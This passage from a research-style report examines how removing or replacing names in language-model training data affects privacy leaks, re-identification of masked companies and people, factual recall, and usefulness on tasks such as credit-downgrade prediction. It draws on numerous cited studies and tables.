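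Names the software misses are harder to spot if it changes a person's surrogate partway through a document. If it turns "Sandy" into "Sara" five times and misses it once, a reader who knows that the software uses one surrogate per person can tell "Sandy" is real. If it instead uses Sara, Sara, Ann, Maria and Maria, "Sandy" could be another surrogate. Osborne, Trotter and colleagues (2025), in *A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers*, simulated missed identifiers in 3,617 hospital documents. They counted a leak when the real name appeared more often than the most repeated surrogate, or at all if the software used only one. When the detector missed one identifier in 1,000, 27.1% of documents leaked with a single surrogate, compared with 0.1% when the software had an even chance of switching at each mention. No person or program searched these documents for the real names.

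All three studies concern a reader looking for leaks, whereas training reinforces whatever recurs. Suppose a detector misses Tench's name in two of 20 repair notices and replaces it with a different surrogate in each of the others. The training data then contains 19 different managers' names, and Tench's appears only once more than each of the others. But if the detector never recognises "Tench" as a name, it appears in all 20 notices, and replacing the other names does nothing to hide it. Doing so may even make Tench more conspicuous, because hers is the only name that stays the same.

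Surrogates also put false statements into the corpus. If a real firm called Birch Utilities exists, the model will learn Alder Water's habits as facts about Birch. Osborne and colleagues' software adds a notice to each file saying that any match with a real person is unintentional, which warns a human reader but would do little for a model in training. Choosing a plausible replacement is also difficult. Madaan, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Token Completion for Text Anonymization*, call the problem under-studied and use a small language model to fill each gap from its context. In a court judgment, their preferred method replaced "23 October 1996" with "30 June", while an earlier one chose "Michaelmas". They also trained models on the altered text and tested them on real text, which is the relevant test for the proposal. They report that their replacements preserved usefulness better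 than the alternatives they tried.

### The anonymised news task of 2015

Training on text with placeholders goes back at least to Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*. To test whether a model could understand a news article, they took summary points from CNN and Daily Mail stories and blanked out one entity in each. But a model could often fill the gap without reading the story. For example, a model trained on Daily Mail stories could probably guess that the missing word in "Could Saccharin help beat X?" is "cancer".

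They therefore replaced every entity in the story and the question with a marker such as ent381. They used coreference software to give the same marker to different mentions of one entity, and shuffled the markers each time the model loaded the story, so ent381 might stand for the BBC on one reading and a footballer on the next. *Relation/Entity-Centric Reading Comprehension* (2020) describes such markers as pointers with no meaning of their own. This makes them unlike a permanent code, which would always stand for the same entity.

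Replacing the names made some of the questions impossible to answer. In *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task* (2016), Chen, Bolton and Manning checked 100 of the CNN questions by hand. The coreference software had made a serious mistake in eight of them, and another 17 were ambiguous or too hard for people to answer with confidence. Their best system answered only four of these 25 questions correctly, compared with 70 of the other 75. They also point out that the markers make the task easier in one respect, because software has already found the entities and grouped their mentions.

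### Pretraining on placeholders

The 2015 models learned one narrow task from anonymised text. Cohen and colleagues pretrained language models on it, and say they know of no earlier attempt to do so. They trained pairs of models at five sizes, from 135 million to 3 billion weights, on 2.5 billion tokens of Wikipedia and the same CNN and Daily Mail stories. They also trained a pair with 1.7 billion weights on 10 billion and 20 billion tokens of more varied text. The two models in each pair had the same design, training settings and amount of text.

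The researchers used a tagger that marks 18 types of entity. They replaced the 11 types that cover names, including facilities, laws and products, and kept the seven that cover dates, amounts and other numbers. In the Alder Water passage, their method should replace the names of the company, the station and Tench, but it would leave account 4471-0932 in place. A developer following the proposal would need a separate search for account numbers and would probably want to keep the names of laws. The researchers drew the placeholders from a set of 100 random identifiers and reused them across documents so that each would appear in too many unrelated contexts to acquire a meaning.

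The table gives the percentage of LAMA's factual questions that each model answered correctly.

| Weights and training tokens | Ordinary, closed-book | Anonymised, closed-book | Ordinary, facts supplied | Anonymised, facts supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 135 million, 2.5 billion | 12.5 | 0.7 | 15.8 | 18.6 |
| 360 million, 2.5 billion | 20.8 | 1.2 | 21.4 | 24.9 |
| 1 billion, 2.5 billion | 34.5 | 3.7 | 42.1 | 46.2 |
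| 1.7 billion, 2.5 billion | 34.7 | 3.9 | 43.2 | 48.5 |
| 3 billion, 2.5 billion | 40.3 | 3.8 | 46.8 | 49.8 |
| 1.7 billion, 10 billion | 27.3 | 2.1 | 36.6 | 42.4 |
| 1.7 billion, 20 billion | 33.8 | 3.7 | 38.9 | 45.6 |

The ordinary 1.7-billion-parameter model did worse at closed-book questions when trained on four times as much text, probably because the smaller corpus is mostly Wikipedia, which covers the same kind of facts as LAMA. The last two rows therefore don't show the effect of scale alone.

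The anonymised models also did better on other tests that supplied the evidence. In the 20-billion-token run, the claim-checking score on the FEVER benchmark rose from 86.0 to 95.1, and accuracy at spotting made-up answers rose from 70.4% to 80.3%. On a broad set of language tasks, the anonymised 1-billion model averaged 65.8% and its counterpart 64.4%, so removing the names did not damage its general grasp of English.

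The anonymised text was nevertheless harder to predict. Loss, the usual measure, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. After 10 billion tokens, the loss on evaluation text was 0.95 for the ordinary model and 2.26 for the anonymised one, equivalent to typical probabilities of about 39% and 10%. The comparison is rough because the two models were given different text. A reader can guess how "Barack Obama was born in" continues, but not "PERSON74 was born in". A model also can't predict which random identifier the software will give to a new name, and a one-in-100 guess adds 4.6 to the loss for that token. Still, the higher loss makes it unlikely that the anonymised models did well on the other tests simply because their training text was easier to predict.

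### Results with retrieval and search

In further tests, Cohen and colleagues used a search program to supply five Wikipedia passages for each question. In the 10-billion-token run, the anonymised model scored 44.9% on Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, and the ordinary model scored 35.7%. On a trivia benchmark, the anonymised model scored 63.4% and the ordinary model 52.8%. The anonymised model declined to answer 19% of the Natural Questions, compared with 11% for the ordinary model. When the search failed to find the right passage, the anonymised model scored 62.7 and the ordinary model 54.3.

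The researchers then made searching optional. The anonymised model searched on 56% of the Natural Questions, and 13.2% of its answers lacked support in the evidence. The ordinary model searched on 41%, and 21.5% of its answers lacked support. This is encouraging for the proposal because a model that searches more often gives an operator more requests to log or refuse, as the argument for removal requires. It is also worrying because the anonymised model makes better use of what it finds if the operator lets the searches through.

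Some of these gains might come from any disturbance of the training text, so the researchers ran two controls. One masked random tokens at the same rate as names, and the other, called entity shuffling, swapped each name for a random name of the same type. With retrieved passages, the model trained with random masking scored 36.9% on Natural Questions and the one trained with entity shuffling scored 38.1%, only slightly above the ordinary model's 35.7%. Random masking also reduced closed-book recall much less than replacing the names did. For the 1.7-billion model at 2.5 billion tokens, random masking lowered the average over LAMA and SQuAD, another question set, from 34.1% to 28.7%, whereas replacing the names lowered it to 2.9%.

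Cohen and colleagues give no closed-book score for entity shuffling, a crude surrogate scheme. That score would have shown whether surrogates suppress recall as strongly as placeholders appear to.

### Did the models lose the knowledge or the question?

The closed-book scores have a serious weakness, because the researchers also replaced names in the questions with placeholders, so a model can't tell whom they are about. The model might also answer with a placeholder, which the software couldn't turn back into a name because the answer never appeared in the question. On most questions about names, a model would therefore score close to zero even if it knew the answers.

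Ordinary models fail in this way. One model in Deußer and colleagues' study correctly answered that the United Kingdom has more science Nobel laureates than any other country in Europe. When the software replaced "Europe" with a placeholder, the model answered with a dummy label instead of a country. A model that has never trained on placeholders may fail even when it is given the evidence. On RGB, a benchmark that includes retrieved passages, GPT-4o mini's score fell from 80% to 32% after replacement.

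Researchers would need to test both kinds of model on both kinds of question to separate the two explanations. Cohen and colleagues report that the ordinary model averaged 34.1% on questions with real names and the anonymised one averaged 2.9% on questions with placeholders. They don't report how the ordinary model did on questions with placeholders. An appendix table gives 2.9% for the anonymised model on questions with real names. If that is a separate measurement, restoring the names did not raise the score, so the wording of the questions explains none of the fall. But the accompanying text discusses real names only in tests that supplied the evidence, so the figure may be the placeholder score repeated.

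In another appendix, the researchers varied the share of detected names they replaced in training. Closed-book accuracy was 20.9% with half of them replaced, 9.0% with three-quarters and 2.9% with all. Whether this is strong evidence that training caused the fall depends on how the researchers prepared the questions, which they don't explain. If they replaced every name in the questions each time, the differences between these models must come from training. If they replaced the same share of names in the questions as in training, accuracy could follow almost the same pattern just because fewer questions kept their names. A model that had kept all its knowledge but could answer only those questions would score 34.1% × 0.5, or about 17%, with half the names replaced, 8.5% with three-quarters and zero with all.

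The continued-pretraining test is also ambiguous. The researchers trained an ordinary model further on anonymised text, and its closed-book accuracy fell only from 34.1% to 28.5%. If the questions contained placeholders, the model was still answering most of what it had answered before, though it is hard to see how it could do that without the names. In that case, replacing the names can explain at most 5.6 points of the 31-point fall in the main test. If the questions kept their names, the result has no bearing on the weakness in the main test. It does suggest that a developer can't make an existing model forget particulars just by switching to anonymised text, although the paper doesn't state how long the further training lasted.

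The appendices therefore don't show how much of the fall is real. Most of it probably is, judging mainly by evidence from elsewhere. The Persian experiment kept the subjects' names in its questions, and deleting the sentences about those subjects still removed about two-thirds of what the model had gained from Persian text. Cohen and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to identify entities from the models' internal activity. It was right 78.4% of the time for the ordinary model and 52.1% for the anonymised one. That is a clear drop, but it suggests the anonymised model still held a lot of information about the entities. Cohen and colleagues don't report how many entities the classifier had to choose from or whether it saw their names.

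### Fine-tuning and scale

Because the models had been trained on so little text, the researchers fine-tuned each one on the training questions for every benchmark before testing it. The anonymised models were fine-tuned on questions with placeholders, which may have helped them when the evidence was supplied. They can copy a single placeholder from the passage, while an ordinary model has to write out a name of several tokens. Chen and colleagues' remark that marked entities make reading easier also applies here.

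A further test suggests that copying placeholders isn't the whole explanation. When Cohen and colleagues restored the real names in FEVER's claims and evidence, the anonymised model's score fell from 93.8 to 89.6, which is still above every ordinary model in the main results. The answers in FEVER are verdicts rather than names, so copying placeholders can't explain that advantage. On three tests of commonsense reasoning, restoring the names lowered the average only from 70.7% to 70.3%. A model trained this way can apparently process ordinary text, so users wouldn't have to anonymise their documents.

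A bigger uncertainty is whether the effect would last in a corpus of normal size, with trillions of tokens, which Cohen and colleagues say is an open question. Their tagger missed about 13% of names. If its misses are independent, both names survive in 0.13 × 0.13, or about 1.7%, of the sentences that link two entities. A fact that appears in 100 such sentences in a corpus of 20 billion tokens would survive intact about twice. A corpus of 4 trillion tokens is 200 times larger and might state the same fact 20,000 times, which would leave about 340 intact copies.

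That might be enough repetition to teach the model the fact, and a larger model could need less. The risk is greatest for national banks and large manufacturers, which appear so often that missing even a small share of their names leaves a lot of text that identifies them. For a minor pumping station with 20 mentions in the whole corpus, the same tagger would probably leave no sentence linking the station to its manager, unless it always misses their names.

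## Recognising an entity after its name is gone

Replacing a name does not always hide whom a text is about. A reader who sees "ORG1 supplies water to the whole of the capital" could probably name the company. Re-identification means matching the clues in a scrubbed text against auxiliary knowledge, which is whatever the reader already knows about the possible entities. Both are necessary, so someone who has never heard of any water company can't name ORG1 however many clues there are, and even an industry expert could not identify it from "ORG1 had a good year".

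Most of the relevant experiments use models trained on ordinary text, with the names left in. If such a model recognises a company whose name has been masked, the remaining text still identifies the company. A model trained only on scrubbed text might still be unable to name the company, because it would have no names to match with the clues.

### Counting clues in bits

A clue that rules out half the candidates provides one bit of information. Identifying one of N equally likely candidates takes log₂ N bits, because N must be halved that many times to reach 1. Identifying one of four companies takes 2 bits, one of 500 about 9, and one of the world's 8 billion people about 33. More generally, a clue that reduces the candidates from N₀ to N₁ provides log₂(N₀ ÷ N₁) bits.

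Suppose Alder Water is one of a million organisations in its country, so identifying it takes 19.9 bits. Placeholders in the masked passage hide the account number and the names of the company, the manager and the pumping station. The table lists the remaining clues. Its figures are invented and apply to a reader who knows which organisations fit each clue.

| Clue in the masked passage | Candidates left | Bits gained |
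|---|---|---|
| It supplies water through mains | 500 | 11.0 |
| It serves one town from one station | 100 | 2.3 |
| The station's manager approves repairs | 50 | 1.0 |
| It pays contractors from an account | 50 | 0 |
| Demand peaks in the early morning | 50 | 0 |
| A second pump has to start before the peak | 25 | 1.0 |

The clues provide 15.3 bits, which is 4.6 too few to identify the company, so 25 companies still fit. Most of the information comes from the line of business, which a filter can't hide without also removing the lesson about pumps. Two of the clues add no information because they are true of nearly every water company.

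Clues also overlap, so adding up their separate values gives too high a total. Suppose one water company in five has to start a second pump before the morning peak. On its own, that clue is worth 2.3 bits and would reduce the last 50 companies to 10. But if those 50 are all small companies with a single station, and half of such companies start a second pump, the clue leaves 25.

The number of remaining candidates depends on what the reader knows as well as on the text. Few people know which water companies let station managers approve repairs, or how many pumps each station runs, and a reader who doesn't would still have 100 candidates. But a single rare detail, such as the dated £2.3 million fine in an earlier example, can be enough to identify the entity for a reader who has heard of it.

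A permanent code such as ORG-58213 would let the reader add clues from other documents, and five more clues worth one bit each would be enough to identify Alder Water.

### Tests on masked companies

Much of the evidence comes from finance. Researchers want to know whether a model can predict share prices from old news, but a model trained on later text may recall what happened next instead of predicting it. To prevent this, they mask the company and then check whether the model can still identify it.

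Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, recognised that removing a company's name might not be enough. They replaced company names in headlines with "Blahblahblah", but expected most models to connect a new iPhone with Apple anyway, so they also used a Google database to replace up to 20 products and services for each company. One of their sample headlines still kept "Halo Infinite", a Microsoft game, after "Microsoft" and "Xbox" were removed. In another, they masked one party to merger talks but left the other's name in. A filter that removes only the entities on a protected list would leave similar clues.

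Later studies measured how often models recognise a masked entity. Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, gave models masked news about large American companies and four candidates to choose from. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, used transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives discuss their results with investors. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, tested both earnings calls and headlines. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, masked Chinese share-price data without any news.

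Engelberg and colleagues (2025) used a more thorough method, which they call entity neutering. According to a Universidad de Chile abstract for a talk on this work, a program masks identifying terms and paraphrases the text until a separate model can no longer identify the company. The studies by Wu and colleagues and by Lopez-Lira and colleagues both used versions of this method.

| Study | What the model saw | Treatment | Correct company |
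|---|---|---|---|
| Dehkordi and colleagues | Up to six news items, four candidates | Names, people, dates and price moves masked | 62–74% (commercial models), 32% (open-weights model) |
| Wu and colleagues | Whole earnings call | 18 types of entity masked | 67% |
| Wu and colleagues | Whole earnings call | Masked and paraphrased | 9% |
| Lopez-Lira and colleagues | Opening statement of an earnings call | Neutered | 31% (small companies) to 66% (large) |
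| Lopez-Lira and colleagues | At least ten headlines from one month | Neutered | 9% (smallest tenth) to 56% (largest) |
| Lopez-Lira and colleagues | One headline | Neutered | 0.6% (smallest tenth) to 7.5% (largest) |
| Engelberg and colleagues | News article | Neutered | No better than chance |
| Zhu and colleagues | Share-price data, five guesses | Ticker and date masked | 10% at most |

### More text, more clues

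Part of the disagreement comes from the amount of text. The transcripts in Wu and colleagues' study average 9,539 tokens, whereas a headline has perhaps a dozen words. In the headline tests, GPT-4o did far better with a month's headlines about a company than with a single headline. It scored 7.5% on single headlines about the largest companies. Lopez-Lira and colleagues compare this with the 1.4% expected from random guessing, but always naming the company with the most headlines would have scored 7.0%.

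In a longer text, details that seem harmless can together identify an entity. In one earnings call, placeholders replaced the names, numbers, places and dates, but the text still described wholesale and retail divisions, design centres, and production held up by political events in an unnamed place. GPT-4o correctly identified the company as the furniture maker Ethan Allen and gave the quarter and year of the call.

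Price data is an exception, because it contains plenty of identifying information that models can't use. A few months of exact prices would distinguish any share from the others in the 300-share index that Zhu and colleagues studied. But when they gave ten leading models 200 masked samples, the best model included the right ticker (a share's trading code) among its five guesses only 10.2% of the time. Five random guesses would succeed about 1.7% of the time, so the masked samples still revealed some information about identity. When the models also had to give a date within seven trading days of the true one, none got both right in more than 1.5% of cases. That figure is much lower than the others partly because it required two correct answers.

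The models may have memorised many of these prices without being able to identify a company from its price. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o the names of large American companies and asked for their month-end share prices. For the ten years before its training data ended, its answers were off by about 3% on average. But a model that can recall a price from a company's name often can't do the reverse, much as in the reversal curse. The two studies used different models and markets, so this is only a likely explanation. A program with a table of past prices could easily look up the company from the price.

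### Four candidates or thousands

Dehkordi and colleagues asked an easier question than the other studies did. Choosing among four companies takes only 2 bits of information, while choosing among all 500 in their sample would take about 9. Wu and colleagues gave their model no list of candidates, so its 67% is more striking, although it also had much more text to work with.

All four candidate companies came from the same sector and size group, and the three wrong ones had about as much news coverage as the right one. Matching the coverage lowered the score a model could get just by preferring companies that are often in the news from 36% to 28%. The baseline was therefore set at 28% instead of the 25% expected from random guessing.

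Dehkordi and colleagues tested decision models, which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. They masked names, people, dates and price movements, but kept revenue, earnings and forecasts because those figures were the news. A separate program found leftover names, tickers or dates in fewer than 0.5% of the records, so these can't explain the models' high scores. They conclude that masking a company's name does not hide which company it is.

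The open-weights model, Laya, chose correctly in 32% of the 400 cases. The 95% confidence interval is about 28% to 37%, so Laya may not have recognised the companies at all. It received the same clues as the commercial models and probably had less knowledge of the companies, though it may also be worse at interpreting text. The clues in the text alone therefore can't explain a score of 74%.

For the proposal, it is often realistic to assume that an attacker has a short list of candidates. If the attacker knows that an incident report concerns one of four local utilities, only two more bits of information from the report are needed to identify which one.

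### Masking and paraphrasing

How deeply the text is rewritten makes the largest difference within a single study. Wu and colleagues first used an ordinary tagger to mask company names, people, places, products, dates and amounts. GPT-4o-mini still named 67% of the companies. Some of these identifications may come from names that the tagger missed, since one surviving mention in a 9,500-token transcript is enough. The rest must come from the wording and descriptions that no tagger marks.

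When Wu and colleagues used Engelberg and colleagues' method instead, GPT-4o-mini named only 9%, even though the method didn't mask more of the text. Placeholders made up about 12% of the neutered text, while the tagger marked about 19% of the tokens as entities. These figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that choosing the right phrases and rewording the rest matters more than masking a large share of the text. For example, the method changed "SEC", the American financial regulator, to "the regulatory body".

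Engelberg and colleagues did better still. After they rewrote more than 500,000 news articles, models identified the articles no more often than chance. The method partly guarantees this result, because the program keeps rewriting an article until a test model fails to identify it, although they did check the articles with several models. News articles are also usually much shorter than earnings calls.

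Lopez-Lira and colleagues found that neutered earnings calls were much easier to identify. GPT-4o recognised every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft, and 31% of those by companies in the smallest third. Several differences could explain why it did better than GPT-4o-mini in Wu and colleagues' test. GPT-4o is the stronger model, and GPT-4o-mini was tested on text it had rewritten itself. The calls that GPT-4o identified took place before its training data ended, so it may have been trained on some of the originals. The rewriting may also have been lighter, since the masked Ethan Allen call keeps much of the speaker's wording.

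Lopez-Lira and colleagues then had GPT-4o reduce each headline to one sentence about how the news might affect the company, and they masked that sentence too. The headline "Amazon Launches Kindle in Mexico" became a statement that an unnamed firm might earn more by reaching new consumers. GPT-4o still identified the company for 46% of Apple's headlines, but for only 0.6% of Nvidia's.

The Apple figure is weak evidence of recognition, because a model that guesses Apple whenever it is unsure would also score well on Apple's headlines. In a broader sample, GPT-4o named the right company for 6.2% of headlines about the largest tenth of companies, while always naming the most-reported company would have been right for 7.0%. Lopez-Lira and colleagues also report that the model could often identify the industry, and it was right for 62% of headlines about consumer companies. Over all five industry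 groups, however, it was right for only 25%, while answering "other" every time would have been right for 52%. Rewriting this drastic does seem to hide most companies, but it also removes nearly everything a reader could have learned from the headline.

Neutering a training corpus would be expensive. In Wu and colleagues' version, the program can mask and paraphrase a text in each of three rounds, so it may rewrite the text six times and test it after each rewrite. For a corpus of 4 trillion tokens, that means generating up to 24 trillion. A developer could use the method only on documents about protected entities, but would have to find those documents first.

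### Well-known and obscure companies

Models recognise large companies more often than small ones in both the earnings calls and the monthly headlines. This fits the theory, because training data contains far more about large companies, so a model can use more clues. Alder Water is much more obscure than even the smallest companies in these tests, which trade on American stock exchanges and publish regular accounts, so a model would probably recognise it less often from similar clues.

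Masking tends to fail for large companies because readers can still work out who they are. Small companies' names tend to stay in the text, because tagging software misses obscure names more often.

A model can recognise the company in a document it has never seen. The calls in Wu and colleagues' main sample took place after the model's training data ended in October 2023. Unless a name had slipped through, the model must have recognised those companies from what it had learned about them in older text. In the test on monthly headlines, GPT-4o named 29% of companies after its cutoff and 21% before it, although the later sample had only 133 cases. Deleting some of the documents about a company therefore won't prevent a model from recognising it in the rest. The developer would have to remove so many that the model never learns much about the company under its real name.

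### Breaking up combinations of clues

In *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus*, Greve and Sablica (2025) tried to break up the combinations of details that identify a company. They replaced the names of the company and its executives in a call by the chip maker AMD, but the text still mentioned a "Financial Analyst Day" in New York on 6 May. Many companies hold investor events in New York, but together with the date, these details point to AMD. Privacy researchers call such details quasi-identifiers because they can identify someone in combination but not alone.

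Greve and Sablica's method swaps details between similar passages from different companies. For example, if a passage about an AMD event is changed to place it in Texas in late March, the combination no longer matches anything AMD did. They tested this on 35 earnings calls, divided into 1,819 passages. In each of 30 trials, they swapped organisation and product names between about 36 pairs of passages and asked two models to name the companies. On the swapped passages, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 93% to 60%, and GPT-4o's from 89% to 56%.

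The models still recognised more than half of the passages because places, dates and descriptions had stayed the same. The swaps affected only about 4% of all the passages. A reader with a whole call could use the other 96%, so these figures are weak evidence of how well swapping would hide a company across a full document. Like surrogates, swaps also put false statements into the corpus, in this case about real organisations and products.

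### People and facilities

None of the studies in the table tested people or facilities, so it is unclear how often a model would recognise Maria Tench or the Quarry Road pumping station. People and facilities differ from companies in ways that can make them easier or harder to re-identify.

An official is easy to identify once the institution is known. Singling out one person in the world takes 33 bits of information, but if Alder Water has 16 managers, singling out one of them takes only 4. "The manager of the Quarry Road pumping station in March 2024" describes exactly one person. Masking Tench's name therefore protects her only as well as her employer and post are masked, at least from a reader who has a staff list. A person's name can also identify the institution. Greve and Sablica removed executives' names because, in a given quarter, an executive's name is enough to identify the company.

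Officials change jobs, which gives them some protection if the text contains no dates, but facilities stay where they are. A planning notice that puts a station 400 metres upstream of a footbridge lets anyone with a map find the station for as long as both exist. A language model may have learned very little about a minor pumping station, but maps, planning records and photographs contain the auxiliary knowledge it lacks.

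In Lukas and colleagues' experiment on European human rights cases, described earlier, a model fine-tuned on the original cases could usually pick a masked name out of a list, while one fine-tuned on scrubbed cases could not. This provides little evidence that models can work out a stranger's identity from clues, because the first model had trained on the same cases with the names included.

Even so, it includes the comparison that the company studies lack. Both models received the same text and question, but only one had learned which names belonged in the gaps.

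### What a name unlocks

Recognising an entity is useful to an attacker only if it leads to further facts. Zhu and colleagues found that names can lead a model to such facts when they had Step-3.5-Flash trade Chinese shares using only price data. When the model could see the real tickers, it justified its decisions with facts that were not in the data, such as that a company was the leading liquor maker. With the tickers masked, it wrote only about returns and volatility. In another test, they gave it no price data, only the tickers and the state of its account. It traded when the tickers were real and held cash when they were masked.

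Masking the names had stopped the model from using facts about the companies that were still stored in its weights. Restoring the names would have let it use those facts again. Filtering training data has an advantage over masking a trained model's input, because a model that never learned the facts cannot recall them when given a name.

Dehkordi and colleagues found a weaker effect. d1-ultra, the model that was best at recognising the companies, predicted price movements about as well with masked news as with the names restored. The correlation between its ranking of the shares and their actual movements was 0.026 with masking and 0.029 without. Perhaps it remembered nothing useful about later prices, or perhaps the names added little because it recognised most of the companies anyway. In either case, a high recognition rate doesn't show that a model can recall particulars about the company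 it has recognised.

### When a model trained on scrubbed text could name the entity

A model trained on perfectly scrubbed text might learn that an unnamed utility lets its station managers approve repairs, but it could not produce the name "Alder Water" from that except by guessing. This protection holds only if the model never gets the auxiliary knowledge that the models in the company tests already had.

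The model can get that knowledge from documents the filter misses. Suppose the developer removes every payment record that names Alder Water but misses a few news reports about its £2.3 million fine. The model may learn from those reports that Alder Water paid the fine. If a scrubbed document mentions the same fine, the model can then identify ORG1 as Alder Water and link the rest of the document to the company. Text in a language that the developer didn't filter could have the same effect. The model would then be able to identify the company about as well as one trained on unfiltered text.

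The model can also get the missing knowledge while someone is using it. With a search tool, it can look up the fine, and the difference then disappears for published facts. If Alder Water uses the model, the first document the model opens will probably contain the company's name. The model might then connect the company's records with something it learned from scrubbed text, though Imran and colleagues' chatbot experiment suggests it would often miss the connection.

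In many cases of misuse, the model would not need to work out the name. Someone who plans to divert Alder Water's payments already knows the company's name and wants to know who approves the payments. Re-identification then works in reverse, because this person starts with the name and public facts about the company and needs to find the matching unnamed utility in what the model has learned. A permanent code makes this possible, as explained earlier. If the placeholders start afresh in each document, a match leads only to that document's contents, and only if the model has memorised them.

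A developer can test scrubbed text before training on it by asking a strong, unfiltered model to name the entities. This is a demanding test because the unfiltered model has auxiliary knowledge that the filtered one should lack. But a pass does not prove the text is safe. Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out that a model that fails to identify a company in one test may still succeed with a different prompt or more context. The result also applies only to the readers the developer tried. Zhu and colleagues' ten models had no table of past prices, and a model that has never read about Alder Water's staff can't show what a former employee would recognise.

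## What removal costs in usefulness

Taking particulars out of training data can make a model less useful in three ways. The model can no longer recall the facts, so it can't give a customer the name of the Quarry Road pumping station's manager. It may also interpret new documents about a company less well, because it lacks background knowledge that would help. And if the developer deletes whole passages, the model may lose some general ability along with the names.

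The loss of recall is intended, but the other two losses are side effects, and their size depends on what the developer removes and how.

### One sentence, two companies

Wu and colleagues illustrate how masking hurts comprehension with the example of a company announcing that it will lay off 10,000 employees. The announcement suggests deepening trouble if it comes from a retailer close to bankruptcy, but it may suggest good cost control if it comes from a highly profitable technology company that is restructuring. Masking the name and number turns both announcements into "FIRM.1 announced it will lay off NUMBER.1 employees", so a reader can't tell which interpretation fits.

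The researchers measured the loss of usefulness on 2,488 earnings calls. GPT-4o-mini read the original transcript of each call and the two masked versions described earlier, one made by a tagger and one by a language model that also paraphrased where necessary. For each version, it estimated the probability that the rating agency S&P would downgrade the company's credit rating within twelve months. The researchers then compared the estimates with the actual downgrades, allowing for the company's industry, size, debts, profits and other features.

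All the calls took place after GPT-4o-mini's training data ended, so the model could not have memorised the outcomes. Any advantage of the original text over the masked text had to come from information that masking removed.

For the original transcripts, an estimate one standard deviation higher was associated with a 6.1-percentage-point higher chance of a downgrade. The figure was 4.7 points for the tagger's version and 4.9 for the paraphrased one, so masking weakened the signal by a fifth or slightly more. When the researchers combined the original and masked estimates, the masked ones added no detectable information. The tagger's version also lowered the figure for two other models, from 5.8 points to 4.9 for GPT-4o and from 7.0 to 4.6 for o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length.

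### Which details matter

Wu and colleagues used the tagger to mask all but one group of entities, so they could see which details were informative.

| Version of the transcript | Rise in downgrade risk per standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|
| Original | 6.1 |
| Only numbers and dates kept | 5.8 |
| Only companies, people and similar groups kept | 5.8 |
| Only products, laws, events and the like kept | 5.1 |
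| Only places and facilities kept | 4.9 |
| All masked | 4.7 |

Keeping either the numbers or the names of companies and people recovered most of the loss, but not all of it, because every partial version still lacked some information from the original text.

The version that kept only the numbers is the most relevant to the proposal, because a filtered model reading an ordinary document would also see every figure but know nothing about the company named. That version lost only 0.3 of the 6.1 points. A model that knew nothing about the companies might lose more, since GPT-4o-mini could still recognise many of them despite the masking. However, paraphrasing hid far more of the companies without making the predictions worse, which suggests that recognising the company contributed little. This comparison is inconclusive, because the paraphrased version may also have kept more of the other details.

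The results also suggest that a developer who replaces names in training text should leave most numbers alone. Deußer and colleagues asked a model what had happened to the euro when its price rose from $1.36 to $1.40, and the model correctly answered that the euro had gained value. When they masked both amounts, the model answered that the euro had lost value. A filter can remove an account number, such as 4471-0932, and keep the cost of the repairs paid for from that account.

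### Missing evidence and changed readings

Wu and colleagues next had GPT-4o-mini score each company on ten factors that S&P uses in its ratings, such as liquidity and competitive position, and quote the passage that best supported each score. Masking removed some of the evidence or led the model to quote a different passage. For competitive position, the model chose the same passage in only 34% of cases after the tagger had masked the text. In other cases, it quoted the same passage but judged the risk differently, usually as higher.

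To divide the loss between these two effects, the researchers compared four sets of scores. One came from the original text, one changed only the evidence, one changed only the readings, and one changed both. If R² is the share of the variation in downgrades that a set of scores helps to explain, the loss from missing evidence is

½ × [(R²(original) − R²(evidence changed)) + (R²(readings changed) − R²(both changed))]

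The formula averages two measurements because the effect of changing the evidence may depend on whether the readings have already changed. Missing or replaced evidence accounted for about 41% of the loss, and changed readings accounted for about 59%. The shares were nearly the same for both masking methods.

These percentages are shares of a small loss. Combined with the company's other features, the original scores explained 22.6% of the variation in downgrades and the masked scores explained 21.8%. The split is therefore better evidence that both effects exist than of their exact sizes.

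Some documents lose much more than others. Wu and colleagues measure this with what they call the anonymisation gap:

gap = |A ÷ ρ − R|

R is the estimate from the original text and A is the estimate from the masked text, both rescaled to the same average and spread. Their correlation, ρ, was about 0.90. When the gap was one standard deviation above average, the tagger-masked estimate lost about 37% of its predictive effect. Calculating the gap doesn't require knowing what later happened to the company, so a developer could measure it on a sample of training documents to find which kinds scrubbing damages most.

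### Why other studies found little harm

Engelberg and colleagues, who invented the paraphrasing method, found much less harm. In a talk abstract, team member Mullins reports that the sentiment of the original and rewritten news articles agreed more than 90% of the time, and that both predicted share returns about equally well. This comparison covers only the articles whose company the models failed to identify. In Cohen and colleagues' tests, models trained on placeholders answered questions better than ordinary models when given the facts.

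All three results can be true because the tasks need different amounts of outside knowledge. An article about collapsing profits is bad news whichever company it concerns, so a reader can judge its sentiment from the words alone. Cohen and colleagues' questions came with passages that often contained the answer. Predicting a downgrade takes more knowledge of the company, because the same plan to borrow can be safe for one company and dangerous for another.

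Wu and colleagues' other tests fit this explanation. When they used the sentiment of earnings calls to explain share returns, masking reduced the effect by only about 6%. The loss was also modest for news headlines, although entities make up 38% of a headline's words and word-pieces, compared with 19% of a call's. The share of text masked is therefore a poor predictor of the loss.

The studies also measure different things. Two sets of estimates can agree in most cases but differ in the few that matter. In Wu and colleagues' study, the original and masked estimates of downgrades had a correlation of 0.91, but the masked ones were clearly worse at predicting downgrades.

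Background knowledge can also mislead. Glasserman and Lin call its effect on how a model reads news "distraction" and note that it could help or harm. Deußer and colleagues tested five models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and four scored higher with the names masked. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 70% to 78%. The researchers suspect that the names triggered false associations.

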